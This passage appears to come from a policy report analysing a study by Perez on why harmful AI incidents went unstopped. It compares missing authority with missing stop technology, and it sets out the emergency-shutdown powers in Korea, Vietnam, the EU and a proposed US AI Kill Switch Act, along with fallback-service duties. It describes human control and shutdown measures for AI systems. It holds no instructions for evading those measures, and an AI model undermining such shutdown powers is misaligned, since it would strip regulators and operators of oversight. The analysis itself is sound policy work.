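The split between authority and technology is more fragile than the 80% figure suggests. One rule assigned all harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, to missing authority, because such cases mainly lack a legal duty to take the content down. However, Perez acknowledges that reliably screening this content in advance is not technically feasible, so a reader could classify many of these cases as missing technology instead. In 249 of the 506 cases, both AI systems gave this rule as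 a reason. Moving all 249 would leave 257 cases of missing authority and 375 of missing technology, reversing the headline result. That is an extreme test, since some of these cases would belong under missing authority even without the rule.

The reversal for physical harm depends less on this rule, since deepfakes seldom injure anyone directly, but it is based on few cases. Of the 30 agentic systems that lacked the technology, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots, and only 6 were software agents. Perez also made this breakdown after the main analysis and had not preregistered it. The reversal is reasonable evidence about cars, but weak evidence about software agents, such as one that orders chlorine.

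With those limits in mind, the results support different rankings for different harms. For a chlorine doser or a robot, the most common gap was a lack of equipment that could stop the system in time, which an operator with full authority can't make up for. This favours the engineers' ranking, with built-in safeguards first. For a system that scores defendants or loan applicants, a procedure should come first, because an automatic trip would have little to measure and a named person or body with the power to suspend the system is more useful. The 340 unused stops are a warning in both cases that having the means to stop a system does not ensure that anyone uses them.

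### Who may order a stop

Measures in Korea and Vietnam and a bill in the US Congress would each give a public official the authority to order a company to stop an AI system.

| | Korea | Vietnam | AI Kill Switch Act (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may order a stop | The head of any central government agency | The competent state agency | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| When | To prevent imminent harm to life or body | After a serious incident, when necessary | After an incident of a kind the law defines |
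| Must companies build the capacity first? | No, the science minister may only recommend it | Not expressly | Yes, if they exceed thresholds for computing power and revenue |
| Status in early October 2026 | In force | In force since March 1, 2026 | Introduced on July 23, 2026, not enacted |

Under a 2020 Korean law on information technology, an official may request an "emergency shutdown", and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the whole central government with no institution behind it. An even greater weakness may be that companies have no duty to build a shutdown function, so a company without one could argue that it has good cause not to comply.

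Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to end a violation of its safety duties, but only after an investigation, so the gap remains. The law also funds research into how to implement the emergency shutdown, which suggests the older law created the power before anyone had worked out how to use it.

Vietnam assigns duties more completely than any other country in Perez's survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The state agency can also require a suspension, but not before an incident occurs. A separate power lets it suspend a system because of a risk of serious harm, but this covers only systems already running when the law took effect, and only while they adapt to it. The adaptation period ends around March 2027 for most systems and around September 2027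 in healthcare, education and finance.

The EU has the opposite gap from Korea's. Its AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to include a stop mechanism, but no public authority may use it. Authorities can, however, order a system withdrawn or recalled.

The American bill would cover both sides. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it as H.R. 9917, and it went to the subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. Developers above the thresholds would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut a system down. The bill sets no order for these four measures. Perez calls it the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a system in operation. It is also the only proposal he found that requires companies to preserve the model and its records when a stop is ordered.

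Existing American state laws rely on developers to report incidents. California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to tell an authority within 24 hours about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, though New York's law does not take effect until January 2027. Neither law gives the authority the power to stop the model.

A public order is a very slow operator procedure. Someone has to notice the problem, inform the agency, persuade an official and reach the company, which then has to act. Overdosed water would reach the first houses within thirty minutes, long before these steps could be completed. An assessor should therefore give public powers no credit against a fast hazard. These powers are useful against harm that continues for days, for example if the supplier knew its dosing model was faulty and refused to withdraw it from the other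 199 waterworks.

Such an order can also create a new hazard for deployers. If the Secretary shut down a model that many waterworks used, they would all need another way to dose their water that same day. The bill addresses this risk by having the Secretary consider requiring, among other measures, the ability to move an operation to a backup system or an earlier version. Perez proposes a broader duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service while AI is unavailable, and finds that neither the AI laws nor existing rules on business continuity impose one. The waterworks could meet such a duty with its old rule-based controller if the controller still works and someone on every shift knows how to switch it on.
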